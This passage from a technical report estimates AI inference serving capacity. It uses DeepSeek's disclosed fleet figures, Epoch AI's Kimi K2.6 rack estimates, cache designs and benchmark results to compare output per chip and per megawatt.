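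At that rate, a service that computed everything afresh would have needed 218 prefill nodes instead of 95, and about 350 nodes in all. Latent attention makes reuse easier because the stored caches are small. Reusing 342 billion tokens means reading about 24 petabytes a day, or roughly 3 gigabytes per second for each prefill node. DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* (2025) gives a peak of more than 40 gigabytes per second per node for its storage system. Outsiders can't observe how often requests hit the cache, but they may find a hint in a price list. DeepSeek charged about a quarter of the normal price for reused R1 input.

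DeepSeek also varied the number of nodes it used for serving, running the service on all available nodes at busy times and releasing some at night for research and training. Serving occupied 278 nodes at its peak, 23 per cent more than the daily average. Applying a midday count to the whole day would have overstated the chip-hours spent on serving. Power readings might not reveal the change, since chips doing research draw power too.

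An observer who knew only the company's total stock of chips would make a much larger error. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If so, less than 4 per cent of them, on average, were serving V3 and R1 that day. Multiplying the whole stock by even an accurate rate per chip would have overestimated output by a factor of nearly 28.

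### Predicting the output from specifications

How well could an observer predict the output if they knew all of this? Mazurek and Schreiber's paper has no prediction for DeepSeek's own fleet, but its formulas allow one. The formulas treat attention and the experts separately, take the slower of memory reading and arithmetic for each, and assume that communication overlaps with both:

time per step = 2 × the larger of (attention time + expert time) and communication time

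with each time calculated for half the batch, as DeepSeek processes the two halves in turn.

Mazurek and Schreiber then correct for imperfect hardware and software. They assume that chips achieve half their rated memory bandwidth, or 1,675 gigabytes per second, and 40 of the network's 50 gigabytes per second. They also reduce the rated arithmetic speeds by about a third.

In a decode group of 144 chips, each chip holds 22.2 gigabytes of weights. About half of that is a full copy of the attention weights, which every chip needs because it handles attention for its own users. The chip reads the 22.2 gigabytes twice per step, once for each half of the batch. Each user adds 0.36 gigabytes, nearly all of it cache. Memory is the slower part here, so for b users per chip the formula becomes

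time per step = (2 × 22.2 + 0.36b) / 1,675 seconds

At 21 tokens per second per user, each step can take up to 47.6 milliseconds, which allows 97 users per chip. The network needs only 27 milliseconds per step, so it does not limit the speed. Each node would then generate 16,300 tokens per second, 1.10 times the disclosed 14,800. The ratio is 1.17 if users receive 20 tokens per second and 1.04 if they receive 22.

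The agreement is partly luck, because most of the accuracy comes from the correction factors. Without them, the formulas give 35,900 tokens per second per node, 2.4 times the disclosed figure. Mazurek and Schreiber call the factors arbitrary and say they may be a leading source of error. The memory factor looks too pessimistic for attention, because DeepSeek's attention software reached 3,000 of the chip's 3,350 gigabytes per second. If all memory reads went that fast, the network would become the limit and the prediction would rise to about 28,700, nearly double the disclosed figure.

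The formulas also leave out multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into DeepSeek's models, which would raise output if DeepSeek used it that day. They fit other systems less well. For LMSYS's decode test with 2,000-token inputs, they give about 30,500 tokens per second per node if the load is spread evenly across experts, which is 37 per cent above the measured rate.

These figures cover decode only. To predict the whole service's output, the observer must also estimate how many nodes prefill occupies, which is harder. At the 70 per cent of rated arithmetic speed that Erdil assumes, a node would process about 150,000 new input tokens per second. The SGLang team measured 50,300, and DeepSeek's production nodes processed 32,200, which is about 15 per cent of their rated arithmetic. With the SGLang team's rate for prefill and Mazurek and Schreiber's for decode, the predicted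 output of the whole fleet is 2.4 million tokens per second, 1.26 times the actual output. With the 70 per cent assumption, the ratio is 1.6.

### Knowing only the number of chips

Suppose the observer knew that 1,814 H800s were serving users, but knew nothing about the model and assumed it was dense. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest openly released dense models, would have been a reasonable stand-in. With 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, an eight-chip server running it has room for 91 users with 4,989 tokens of context each, and can generate at most about 3,800 tokens per second. The whole fleet could generate at most 870,000 tokens per second, less than half of what DeepSeek's chips actually generated.

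DeepSeek exceeded this ceiling by a factor of 2.2, even though the ceiling assumes perfect hardware and no time spent on prefill. Storing the cache at 8 bits raises the ceiling to 1.7 million, which is still below DeepSeek's figure. A regulator who used such a ceiling to check a declaration would have concluded that DeepSeek was hiding more than half of its chips.

| Assumed model | Method | Output tokens per second | Ratio to disclosure |
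|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 405 billion | Decode ceiling | 870,000 | 0.45 |
| Dense, 405 billion | With prefill and sustained speeds | 370,000 | 0.19 |
| Dense, 70 billion | Decode ceiling | 3,310,000 | 1.7 |
| Dense, 70 billion | With prefill and sustained speeds | 1,650,000 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Decode from Mazurek and Schreiber, prefill from LMSYS | 2,450,000 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Decode from Mazurek and Schreiber, prefill at 70% of rated arithmetic | 3,160,000 | 1.6 |
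| DeepSeek-V3 | Disclosed | 1,940,000 | 1 |

The corrected estimates for dense models use the sustained speeds from the Llama example and DeepSeek's ratio of 3.6 input tokens to each output token, with no reuse of stored caches. For the 405B model, the corrected estimate is less accurate than the simpler one because it accounts for hardware losses but still assumes the wrong model. An observer who had guessed 70 billion parameters would have come within 15 per cent of the true figure, but only by coincidence. V3 does about half as much arithmetic per token as the 70B model and has a much smaller cache, but it has nearly ten times as many parameters to hold in memory.

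Most of the 405B estimate's error comes from the cache. If V3 had the same cache per token as Llama 3.1 405B, Mazurek and Schreiber's formulas would give about 2,300 output tokens per second per decode node instead of 16,300.

### The replication on 96 H100s

In May 2025, the SGLang team reported 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node on 12 rented nodes of eight H100s, running V3 with 2,000-token inputs. Both figures are well above the 32,200 new input tokens and 14,800 output tokens that DeepSeek reported from production. However, the 12 nodes never produced both rates at once. The team tested prefill on four nodes and decode on nine in separate runs, and assumed in each that the other stage would keep up.

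The output rate also depended on shorter texts and slower service. Each user waited about 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 tokens per second, half the speed that DeepSeek's users received. The choice of speed can matter enormously. In tests of R1 on H100s with 8,000-token inputs, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports only 74 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50, while the highest rate in any set-up was 1,376. (Newer chips relax this trade-off: SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X* gives 7,073 per chip at 37 per user for Nvidia's GB200 racks.)

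For a closer comparison with DeepSeek, LMSYS ran decode with caches of 4,000 tokens and got 17,373 output tokens per second per node. It simulated multi-token prediction by artificially slowing the attention stage and assuming that the model would accept 70 per cent of the drafted tokens. The result was 7 per cent below a performance profile published by DeepSeek and 17 per cent above DeepSeek's production rate. Combined with the 50,300 input tokens per second that LMSYS measured for 4,096-token inputs, and with DeepSeek's ratio of new input to output, this decode rate implies an average of about 11,200 output tokens per second per node across a whole fleet, compared with DeepSeek's 8,600.

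The disclosed output is plausible for these chips and, if anything, a little low. The shortfall is greatest in prefill, where the rate in DeepSeek's own profile is nearly twice its rate in production. LMSYS doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek may keep spare prefill nodes so that users don't wait when many requests arrive together, and real traffic is less steady than test traffic. An observer who assumed that commercial services run at benchmark rates would have overestimated DeepSeek's output by about 30 per cent.

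The replication also shows that throughput depends heavily on software. The team's first configuration spread each copy of the model over two nodes, without separate prefill and decode or large groups of experts. On the same kind of chip, the full system generated 5.2 times as many tokens per second. DeepSeek had publicly released several of the necessary programs that February, so other operators could achieve much of this gain within months without buying more chips.

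### Cache designs since V3

Some later models kept latent attention unchanged. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has over a trillion parameters, but Mazurek and Schreiber describe its architecture as essentially the same as V3's with more experts. Its cache is therefore still about 70 kilobytes per token. The additional weights leave less memory for users, so fewer users fit on a given set of chips.

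DeepSeek has since changed its design. LMSYS (2026) describes the attention in DeepSeek V4 as a hybrid that includes a sliding window, a compressor and an indexer. A sliding window covers only the most recent tokens, so its cache stops growing once the text is longer than the window. A compressor combines the entries for several tokens into one. An indexer selects which earlier entries the model reads for the next token. This reduces reading but not storage, so the simplifying assumption that the chips read their full memory in every step no longer holds.

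In designs like this, the cache's average number of bytes per token changes with the length of the text. To calculate it, an observer needs the window length and degree of compression for each kind of layer.

The value of a smaller cache also depends on the length of the text. By Mazurek and Schreiber's formulas, storing half as many entries would raise V3's decode output at 4,989 tokens of context from 16,300 to about 28,700 tokens per second per node. Shrinking the cache further would add nothing, because the network would then be the limit. At 32,768 tokens and the same speed per user, V3 would produce only about 2,600 tokens per second per node, while a version that stored a tenth as many entries would produce about 24,000. Changing the attention design could therefore add little to the capacity of a chat service but multiply the capacity of agents working through long documents.

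## Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's 72-chip racks

Kimi K2.6 uses the same kind of compressed cache as DeepSeek-V3, so much of the arithmetic for DeepSeek's service also applies to it. In May 2026, Epoch AI used Kimi K2.6 to estimate serving capacity, first for one rack and then for the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) credits the estimate to Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla and describes articles in the series as informal pieces that represent individual views.

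The rack is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips with fast links. Together the chips can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, hold 13.4 terabytes in memory and read 576 terabytes from it per second. The newer GB300 version has the same memory bandwidth but about 50% more arithmetic speed and memory. K2.6 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

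Epoch AI assumes 4-bit weights, which take up 500 gigabytes, and an 8-bit cache. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Each user receives at least 35 tokens per second, averaged over the whole request, including the wait for the first token.

Serving Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on fast links between chips. K2.5, the previous version, appears to have the same architecture. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* explains that its router picks eight of 384 experts in each of 60 layers, so the chips exchange data about 120 times in every pass through the model. Each chip in a rack can send data to the others about 36 times faster than a B200 can send it from one eight-chip server to another. The rack's chips and the B200 are both from the Blackwell generation, but the best rack configuration processed 3.1 times as many tokens per chip as the best B200 configuration.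 Estimating serving capacity therefore requires knowing how Blackwell chips are connected as well as how many there are. Epoch AI counts only GB200s and GB300s and assumes they are all in 72-chip racks.

### The time for one batch

Epoch AI calculates how long a rack takes to serve B requests together. In prefill, each input token takes two operations per active parameter, or 64 billion. For 8,000 tokens, that is 0.71 milliseconds per user at the rack's 4-bit speed. Attention adds about 0.2 milliseconds, because the model also compares each token with the tokens before it, at 8-bit precision and half the speed. Epoch AI rounds the total to 1 millisecond:

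prefill arithmetic = 1 × B milliseconds

prefill memory = 0.9 + 0.0005 × B milliseconds

The chips read the weights only once, in 0.9 milliseconds, and then write the new caches to memory. The arithmetic takes longer than this memory traffic for almost any batch.

In decode, reading the 500 gigabytes of weights for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes 868 milliseconds in all, however many users share it. Reading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer:

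decode memory = 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

decode arithmetic = 0.3 × B milliseconds

Memory is the slower part here at every batch size.

### Chunked prefill and speculative decoding

If prefill and decode take turns, the memory system is mostly idle during prefill and the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode. Chunked prefill makes use of that idle time. The software divides each new input into chunks and adds a chunk to each decode step, so the chips can work on new inputs while they wait for weights and caches to arrive from memory. With perfect overlap, the time to complete B requests is the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total memory time, which Epoch AI gives as

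cycle time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 users. The rack would need 2.2 seconds for 869 requests if the stages took turns, but needs 1.3 seconds when they overlap. Overlapping them raises output by two-thirds, to about 667,000 tokens per second. Adding more users doesn't raise it further, because arithmetic is now the limit.

In practice the overlap is imperfect. Tokens from different requests can go through the weights together, but each request has its own cache, so the chips have to run attention separately for prefill and decode. According to Epoch AI, whose detailed calculation allows for this, it makes little difference at 8,000 tokens of input and more with longer inputs.

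Speculative decoding instead reduces the memory time, because one read of the weights and caches can yield several tokens when the main model accepts the small model's drafts. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple decode output at a given batch size. The gain for whole requests is smaller because prefill is no faster.

Speculative decoding raises output only while memory is the limit, because checking several tokens at once takes more arithmetic per pass and the work on rejected drafts is wasted. Dividing the memory time in Epoch AI's cycle formula by three raises output for 200 users from about 206,000 to 620,000 tokens per second, but the maximum stays at 667,000. The rack reaches this maximum with about 220 users instead of 869. Speculative decoding therefore helps an operator with few users, or one that promises high speeds, far more than an operator whose racks are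 already full.

### Checking the arithmetic

Several of Epoch AI's published numbers are inconsistent. The cycle formula uses 0.5 milliseconds of decode arithmetic per user, but the derivation before it gives 0.3. Recalculating from the model's dimensions (61 layers with 64 attention heads each) gives 0.28, so 0.3 looks right. The 0.5 may be the memory figure, copied by mistake. With 0.3, the crossover moves from 869 users to about 1,090, and the maximum output rises from 667,000 to 769,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI also describes the 0.3 milliseconds as the time for each decoding step, but it can only be the time for all 1,000 steps.

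A GB200 rack's output before any correction for losses appears as 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. The lower figure agrees better with Epoch AI's uncorrected total of 36 billion tokens per second for all racks. There are about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, and a GB300 rack produces 1.5 times as much as a GB200 rack if arithmetic is the limit. The total is then 35.7 billion with 610,000 and 37.4 billion with 640,000.

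Two other slips hardly affect the result. Epoch AI gives the cache as 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens but 265 mebibytes (278 megabytes) at 8,500, though a longer text must have a larger cache. The second calculation seems to leave out the numbers that encode position. The article on Epoch AI's website also gives the average length during decode as half the sum of input and output, which would be 4,500 tokens. The newsletter version gives it as the input plus half the output, which is the 8,500 tokens used in the calculation.

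The assumption about precision could matter more. Epoch AI lists the weights as INT4, a format for 4-bit whole numbers, but uses the chips' speed for FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. An operator has to convert the weights to get that speed. Baseten's *How we built the fastest Kimi K2.5 on Artificial Analysis* describes such a conversion for K2.5, and SemiAnalysis tested a version already in Nvidia's FP4 format. If an operator kept the original weights and calculated at 8 bits, most of the prefill arithmetic would take twice as long.

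### InferenceX and the three corrections

The formulas so far leave out software losses and the time chips spend communicating. Epoch AI estimated these from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes the benchmark's original design. A test program sends requests to a server running on real chips and keeps a fixed number in progress. It repeats the test with 4, 8, 16 and more requests at a time, which shows how total output rises as speed per user falls. The requests consist of random tokens, so the server can't save work by reusing stored caches. The tests use three combinations of input and output length: about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, 1,000 in and 8,000 out, and 8,000 in and 1,000 out.

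SemiAnalysis asked Nvidia and AMD to submit settings close to those in their own public guides, so the results show what a competent operator can get from publicly available software. A lab with its own serving software may do better. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the tests now rerun whenever a configuration changes, and anyone can inspect the logs behind each result.

Epoch AI compared its predictions with measurements from 111 runs of K2.5 on various Nvidia chips, using the wait for the first token and the time per token after that. It then chose the three correction factors that minimised the typical error: 65 per cent of rated arithmetic speed, 30 per cent of rated bandwidth and a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. It could estimate the factors separately because each one matters most under different conditions. For example, the fixed delay dominates when there are few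 users and steps are short, while arithmetic speed mostly determines how long a large batch of long inputs takes.

The fit shows how far the formulas are from typical tested performance, but the individual factors are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's 30 per cent factor for bandwidth also includes the time for moving data between chips, which the formulas omit, so it does not measure the speed of the memory alone. DeepSeek's attention software reached about 90 per cent of the rated memory bandwidth on H800s.

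The fit also does not establish that the factors hold for a full rack. Epoch AI uses one value of each factor for all chips and settings, and it acknowledges that the K2.5 and K2.6 experiments with the highest throughput ran on systems much smaller than 72 chips. Its corrected predictions match the measurements fairly well, but it fitted the factors to those same runs, so the match is not an independent test.

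The corrections reduce the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second per rack, and the simple formula gives a similar answer. At 35 tokens per second, a request can last 28.6 seconds, including 5 seconds of delays. In the other 23.6 seconds, the rack can do the arithmetic for about 10,200 requests if each needs 1.5 milliseconds at rated speed, or 11,800 if each needs 1.3. That makes 357,000 or 412,000 tokens per second. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI's calculation treats attention separately and includes speculative decoding.

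SemiAnalysis has measured much lower output. Its best run of K2.5 on GB200s in April 2026 processed 12,587 tokens per second per chip, counting both input and output. With about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, about a ninth of that was output, or 1,400 tokens per second per chip and 100,000 per rack. A later SemiAnalysis comparison, *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X*, gives 13,143 input and output tokens per second per chip, or about 105,000 output tokens per second per rack.

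| Basis of the estimate | Output tokens per second per GB200 rack |
|---|---|
| Simple cycle formula, no losses | 667,000 |
| Epoch AI's detailed calculation, no losses | 610,000 or 640,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate after calibration | 400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis' best run in April 2026, scaled to 72 chips | 100,000 |

Speculative decoding accounts for part of the fourfold gap between the last two rows. The April run didn't use it, and Epoch AI's estimate of its benefit would raise the measured figure to between 160,000 and 200,000. The test also ran prefill and decode on separate chips, so neither stage could use the other's chips when they were idle. On the other hand, SemiAnalysis measures speed per user only from the first token, and the measured output at 35 tokens per second would be lower under Epoch AI's stricter definition.

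A best estimate for an operator using public software in mid-2026 should probably be between 100,000 and 200,000. Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 is more useful to a monitor who wants to allow for better software.

### From one rack to 3.4 million chips

Multiplying the corrected rates by the 48,000 racks gives Epoch AI's totals: 20 billion output tokens per second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. The number of racks comes from estimates of chip sales. If each rack produced only what SemiAnalysis measured, the total for 8,000-token inputs would be about 5 billion.

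The GB300s may also contribute less than their specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* reports that a GB300 produced only 11 per cent more tokens than a GB200 when each user received 64 tokens per second, and 5 to 9 per cent more at higher speeds. The GB300's 50 per cent advantage in arithmetic would raise output more with larger batches.

These totals cover only the racks, which account for about 40 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips. They overstate what the racks deliver, because the calculation assumes that operators have installed every chip sold and use them all to serve one model, with none left for training or research.

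Epoch AI compared the totals with possible demand from software engineers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. It estimated that Meta's staff use about 1 million output tokens per person per day. It also cited reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and around 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all daily users consumed tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

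Epoch AI estimates that the racks could meet all of this demand with 25,000 tokens of input, but only the lower end with 128,000. If the racks produced a quarter of the estimated output, they would fall short of the upper end even with 25,000. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while its indicators of demand have been growing about tenfold a year. These indicators don't measure the size of the models being used, so a shift to small models could relieve the shortage without any new chips.

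### Why longer inputs cost so much

The cost of long inputs comes mostly from attention during prefill. An input 16 times as long needs 16 times as much arithmetic with the weights. But attention compares 16 times as many tokens with 16 times as many others, which is 256 times the work. Applying Epoch AI's formulas to the model's dimensions, and counting only the earlier tokens that each token attends to, gives these times per request on a GB200 rack at its rated speed:

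| Work for one request | 8,000 tokens in | 25,000 tokens in | 128,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill arithmetic with the weights | 0.7 ms | 2.2 ms | 11 ms |
| Prefill arithmetic for attention | 0.2 ms | 1.7 ms | 45 ms |
| Decode arithmetic | 0.3 ms | 0.7 ms | 3 ms |
| Total arithmetic | 1.2 ms | 4.6 ms | 60 ms |
| Reading the cache in decode | 0.5 ms | 1.6 ms | 8 ms |

Attention takes up a fifth of the prefill arithmetic at 8,000 tokens and four-fifths at 128,000. Total arithmetic grows about fiftyfold, a little more than the fortyfold drop in Epoch AI's rounded totals. Reading the cache limited Llama 3.1 70B's output on long texts, but K2.6's cache is so small that prefill arithmetic becomes the limit instead.

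This holds only if the server processes the whole input from scratch for every request, as Epoch AI assumes for simplicity. DeepSeek's service took 56 per cent of its input from stored caches, and coding agents can reuse far more, because each of their requests repeats the session so far and adds a little new text at the end. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX that replays the pattern of 393 recorded sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a server could in theory take a median of 99.2 per cent of the input from stored caches.

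If a server has already cached 127,000 of 128,000 input tokens, the arithmetic per request falls from 60 milliseconds to less than 4, and reading the cache, which takes 8 milliseconds, becomes the limit. By these formulas, the rack would produce about seven times as many tokens at its rated speeds, or about three times as many with Epoch AI's corrections. Caching would therefore remove much of the fortyfold penalty for long inputs.

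An operator needs suitable software to benefit from this. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, 24 GB200s ran agent sessions of about 200,000 tokens. Four software changes together roughly tripled output per chip: sending requests to the chips that already held their caches, moving spare caches to other memory, drafting tokens with a small model, and separating prefill from decode.

Epoch AI later adopted a workload of this kind. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares chips by how well they serve AI agents. According to the Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in this index has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their 8-bit arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold.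 The newer formulas seem to overestimate throughput. When Epoch AI checked them against Moonshot's later model Kimi K3, a GB300's measured throughput was about half the prediction.

Researchers don't agree on how long a typical agent request is. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* reports a mean input of about 27,000 tokens for its recorded coding sessions, close to Epoch AI's middle setting. The AgentX median is five times as high, partly because AgentX includes only sessions with at least 20 requests, while Artificial Analysis shortens sessions to fit the models it tests. Epoch AI's total is 12 times as high for 25,000 tokens as for 128,000, so the choice of dataset can change the estimate more than any of the corrections for hardware and software.

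### The choice of model

After context length, the choice of model is probably the assumption that matters most. Epoch AI chose K2.6 because it was the most capable open model on Epoch's own index at the time, but most leading services use closed models of unknown size. Prices give a rough idea of how serving costs compare. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, and OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve. If cost is proportional to chip time, the same racks would produce about 5 billion tokens per second with GPT-5.5, instead of 20 billion with K2.6.

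By the same reasoning, the racks could produce more tokens with GPT-5.4 mini than with K2.6. Its price is similar, so with a 50 per cent margin it would cost half as much to serve, and output could reach about 40 billion tokens per second. Margins are guesses, and companies don't always set prices by cost, but two models from one company could still differ in output by a factor of seven or eight.

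Speed per user can have an equally large effect, though only for fast services. In SemiAnalysis' tests of the K2 models, GB200s processed roughly 13,000 tokens per second per chip whether users received 36 or 50 tokens per second. The rate fell to about 6,900 at 74 tokens per second per user, and to about 1,500 at 99. Epoch AI's minimum of 35 is in the range where speed per user barely affects throughput, so a moderate error there would change little. Outsiders can also time a public service, but they have no comparable way to measure the size of a closed model.

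## One megawatt on older and newer chips

An observer may know how much power a data centre has without knowing which chips are inside. One equation then links power to output:

tokens per second = IT power in watts × tokens per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so a megawatt of equipment produces a million tokens per second if it generates one token per joule. The number of tokens per joule is harder to estimate than the power, because it depends on the chip, the model, the software and the speed per user.

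In October 2025, Chen and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, at 90 tokens per second per user. One megawatt of data-centre capacity produced about 900,000 tokens per second with H100s and 2.8 million with B200s, or 0.9 and 2.8 tokens per joule. At about 180 tokens per second per user, the B200's advantage grew from threefold to sevenfold. The gap was also wider with a larger model, DeepSeek R1. At 30 tokens per second per user, a GB200 rack produced about eight times as many tokens per megawatt as an H200 server, although the rack used 4-bit arithmetic and the server used 8-bit.

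Those rates divide output by the power of the whole facility, so an observer should multiply them by facility power, not IT power. Other published rates count only the power the chips draw. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable.

### Rated power and actual power

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) estimates the facility power each chip needs by adding up the rated power of every component, including processors and network equipment, and then adding electrical distribution losses and cooling power. For a B200, the total is 2.17 kilowatts, although the chip itself is rated at only 1 kilowatt. A one-megawatt site can therefore power about 460 B200s, whose own ratings add up to 46 per cent of the site's power.

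SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* calls this total a capacity model, not a measurement. Chips that serve users usually draw less power than their rating. Chen and colleagues expect that a system never reaches its rated power while memory bandwidth limits decode. Nvidia's published figures for a coding-agent benchmark imply that each H200 drew about 540 watts, roughly 77 per cent of the 700-watt rating listed by Spheron, a company that rents out chips.

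Operators also need spare capacity for busy hours. DeepSeek's service used 278 servers at its peak but an average of 227 over the day, so a site built only for that service would have used about 82 per cent of its servers on average. Idle servers still draw some power, so the site would produce fewer tokens per joule at quiet times.

The estimate of chip power therefore depends on whether the observer's one-megawatt figure comes from a planning document or a meter. *Where Do the Joules Go?* puts AI chips at 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's power or energy use, a 2026 estimate that draws on earlier research. If a site draws one megawatt, its chips would receive 500 to 700 kilowatts. If a site is only rated at one megawatt and holds 460 B200s running at 77 per cent of their rated power, the chips would receive about 355 kilowatts.

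### Agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that expresses capacity as a number of agents. Each simulated agent replays recorded sessions of up to 200 turns in which coding agents fixed problems in public software projects. The replies are mostly short, with a median of about 150 tokens according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*. The benchmark replaces each tool call with a pause as long as the tool would typically take, usually about a second.

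Operators may reuse stored caches, draft tokens with speculative decoding and run prefill on separate chips, as they would in a commercial service. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches between the last two values for the largest number the system can sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lowest tier requires at least 20 tokens per second on three-quarters of requests and a first token within 10 seconds on 95 per cent of them. The other tiers require 60 tokens per second with a first token within 5 seconds, and 180 tokens per second with a first token within 3 seconds.

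Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, lists the launch results at the lowest tier:

| System | Agents per megawatt of chip power | Who configured it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300, 72-chip rack | 61,354 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B300, single server | 21,053 | Nvidia |
| AMD MI355X | 3,551 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | 2,594 | Artificial Analysis |

Nvidia's technical article gives the same values, rounded, for the GB300 and H200, but it labels the lowest tier as 30 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, and a second Nvidia article both give 20. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, later reported 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300. That may reflect an improved configuration, since Artificial Analysis accepts new submissions, but the figure doesn't fit the roughly twentyfold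 lead over the H200 that Callahan also gives. The launch figures are safer to use. Artificial Analysis has since made total throughput per megawatt, including input tokens from stored caches, its main result, so its newer results are not directly comparable with the launch figures.

Nvidia compared the GB300 only with the H200 in its articles and advertised "up to 20x" as many agents per megawatt. It left out AMD's chip and its own B300 server, which supported about a third as many agents as the GB300 rack. In the second article, it emphasised the two slower tiers. Nvidia had tuned the GB300 configuration itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and cautioned that the H200 might have more room for improvement. The ratio of 24 between the two launch values therefore probably overstates the difference in hardware.

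The rack's 2.9-fold lead over the B300 server comes largely from the fast links among its 72 chips. The remaining factor of eight, between the B300 and the H200, comes from a combination of newer chips, number formats and tuning. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, and its published version stores most of them at 4 bits. In their first tests, Shan and colleagues did not run that version on the H200. At 8 bits, the weights would take 1.6 terabytes, more than the 1.13 terabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s.

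A megawatt in this benchmark covers only the chips and their memory. With chips taking 50 to 70 per cent of the site's power, each megawatt the site draws would support about 31,000 to 43,000 agents on GB300s, or 1,300 to 1,800 on H200s. Nvidia's per-chip figures of 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200 are easier to apply to a known stock of chips.

### One model on three chips

SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, which also supplied the Kimi measurements, allows a closer comparison of chips because it tests one model at many speeds per user. The table combines results for DeepSeek R1 on H100s with results from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. As in the Kimi tests, the rates include about 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens.

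| Tokens per second per user | H100 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 116 | 1,388 | 2,207 |
| 50 | 74 | 982 | 1,779 |
| 75 | 50 | 647 | 1,457 |
| 100 | 26 | 249 | 1,221 |
| 200 | no result | no result | 592 |
| Highest rate in any set-up | 1,376 | 2,965 | 15,868 |

At 50 tokens per second per user, an H200 processed 13 times as many tokens as an H100, although both chips have the same arithmetic speed and ran the model at 8 bits. The H200 has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and nearly 1.8 times the memory. One server of H200s can hold R1's weights with about 450 gigabytes left for caches, while R1 needs at least two servers of H100s, which have to exchange data over a slower network.

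Memory probably doesn't explain the whole factor of 13. The H100 results all date from one week in February 2026 and come only from software that spreads the model over several servers, whereas the H200 tests continued until May and included simpler set-ups. DeepSeek's disclosure suggests that the H100 can do far better. Its H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, averaged about 2,800 tokens per second each in February 2025, excluding cached input, which is twice the highest H100 rate in the table. DeepSeek's rate benefited from shorter texts and from serving each user only 20 to 22 tokens per second, but a larger share of its tokens were output, which takes more chip time.

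The B300's lead over the H200 is easier to interpret at 50 tokens per second per user, because both results use 8-bit numbers and the same serving program, SGLang. The B300 was 1.8 times as fast there, close to the ratio of about 1.7 between the chips' memory bandwidths. Its lead grew to almost five times at 100 tokens per second per user, where the H200 was near the limit of its range. The highest B300 rate is less informative about the chip, since SemiAnalysis also tested 4-bit numbers and another serving program.

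*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) includes comparisons that isolate some of the other effects. On R1, a GB300 rack reached up to 100 times the H100's rate per chip at 4 bits and up to 65 times at 8 bits, which suggests that moving from 8 bits to 4 raises the rate by a factor of about 1.5. At 60 tokens per second per user, a GB200 in a 72-chip rack produced almost three times as much as a B200, mainly because of the faster links. Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's built-in speculative decoding, lowered the cost of a million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057 in one 4-bit set-up.

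| What mainly differs | Comparison on DeepSeek R1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, with some difference in software | H200 to H100 at their highest rates | 2.2 |
| Memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed | B300 to H200 at 50 tokens per second per user | 1.8 |
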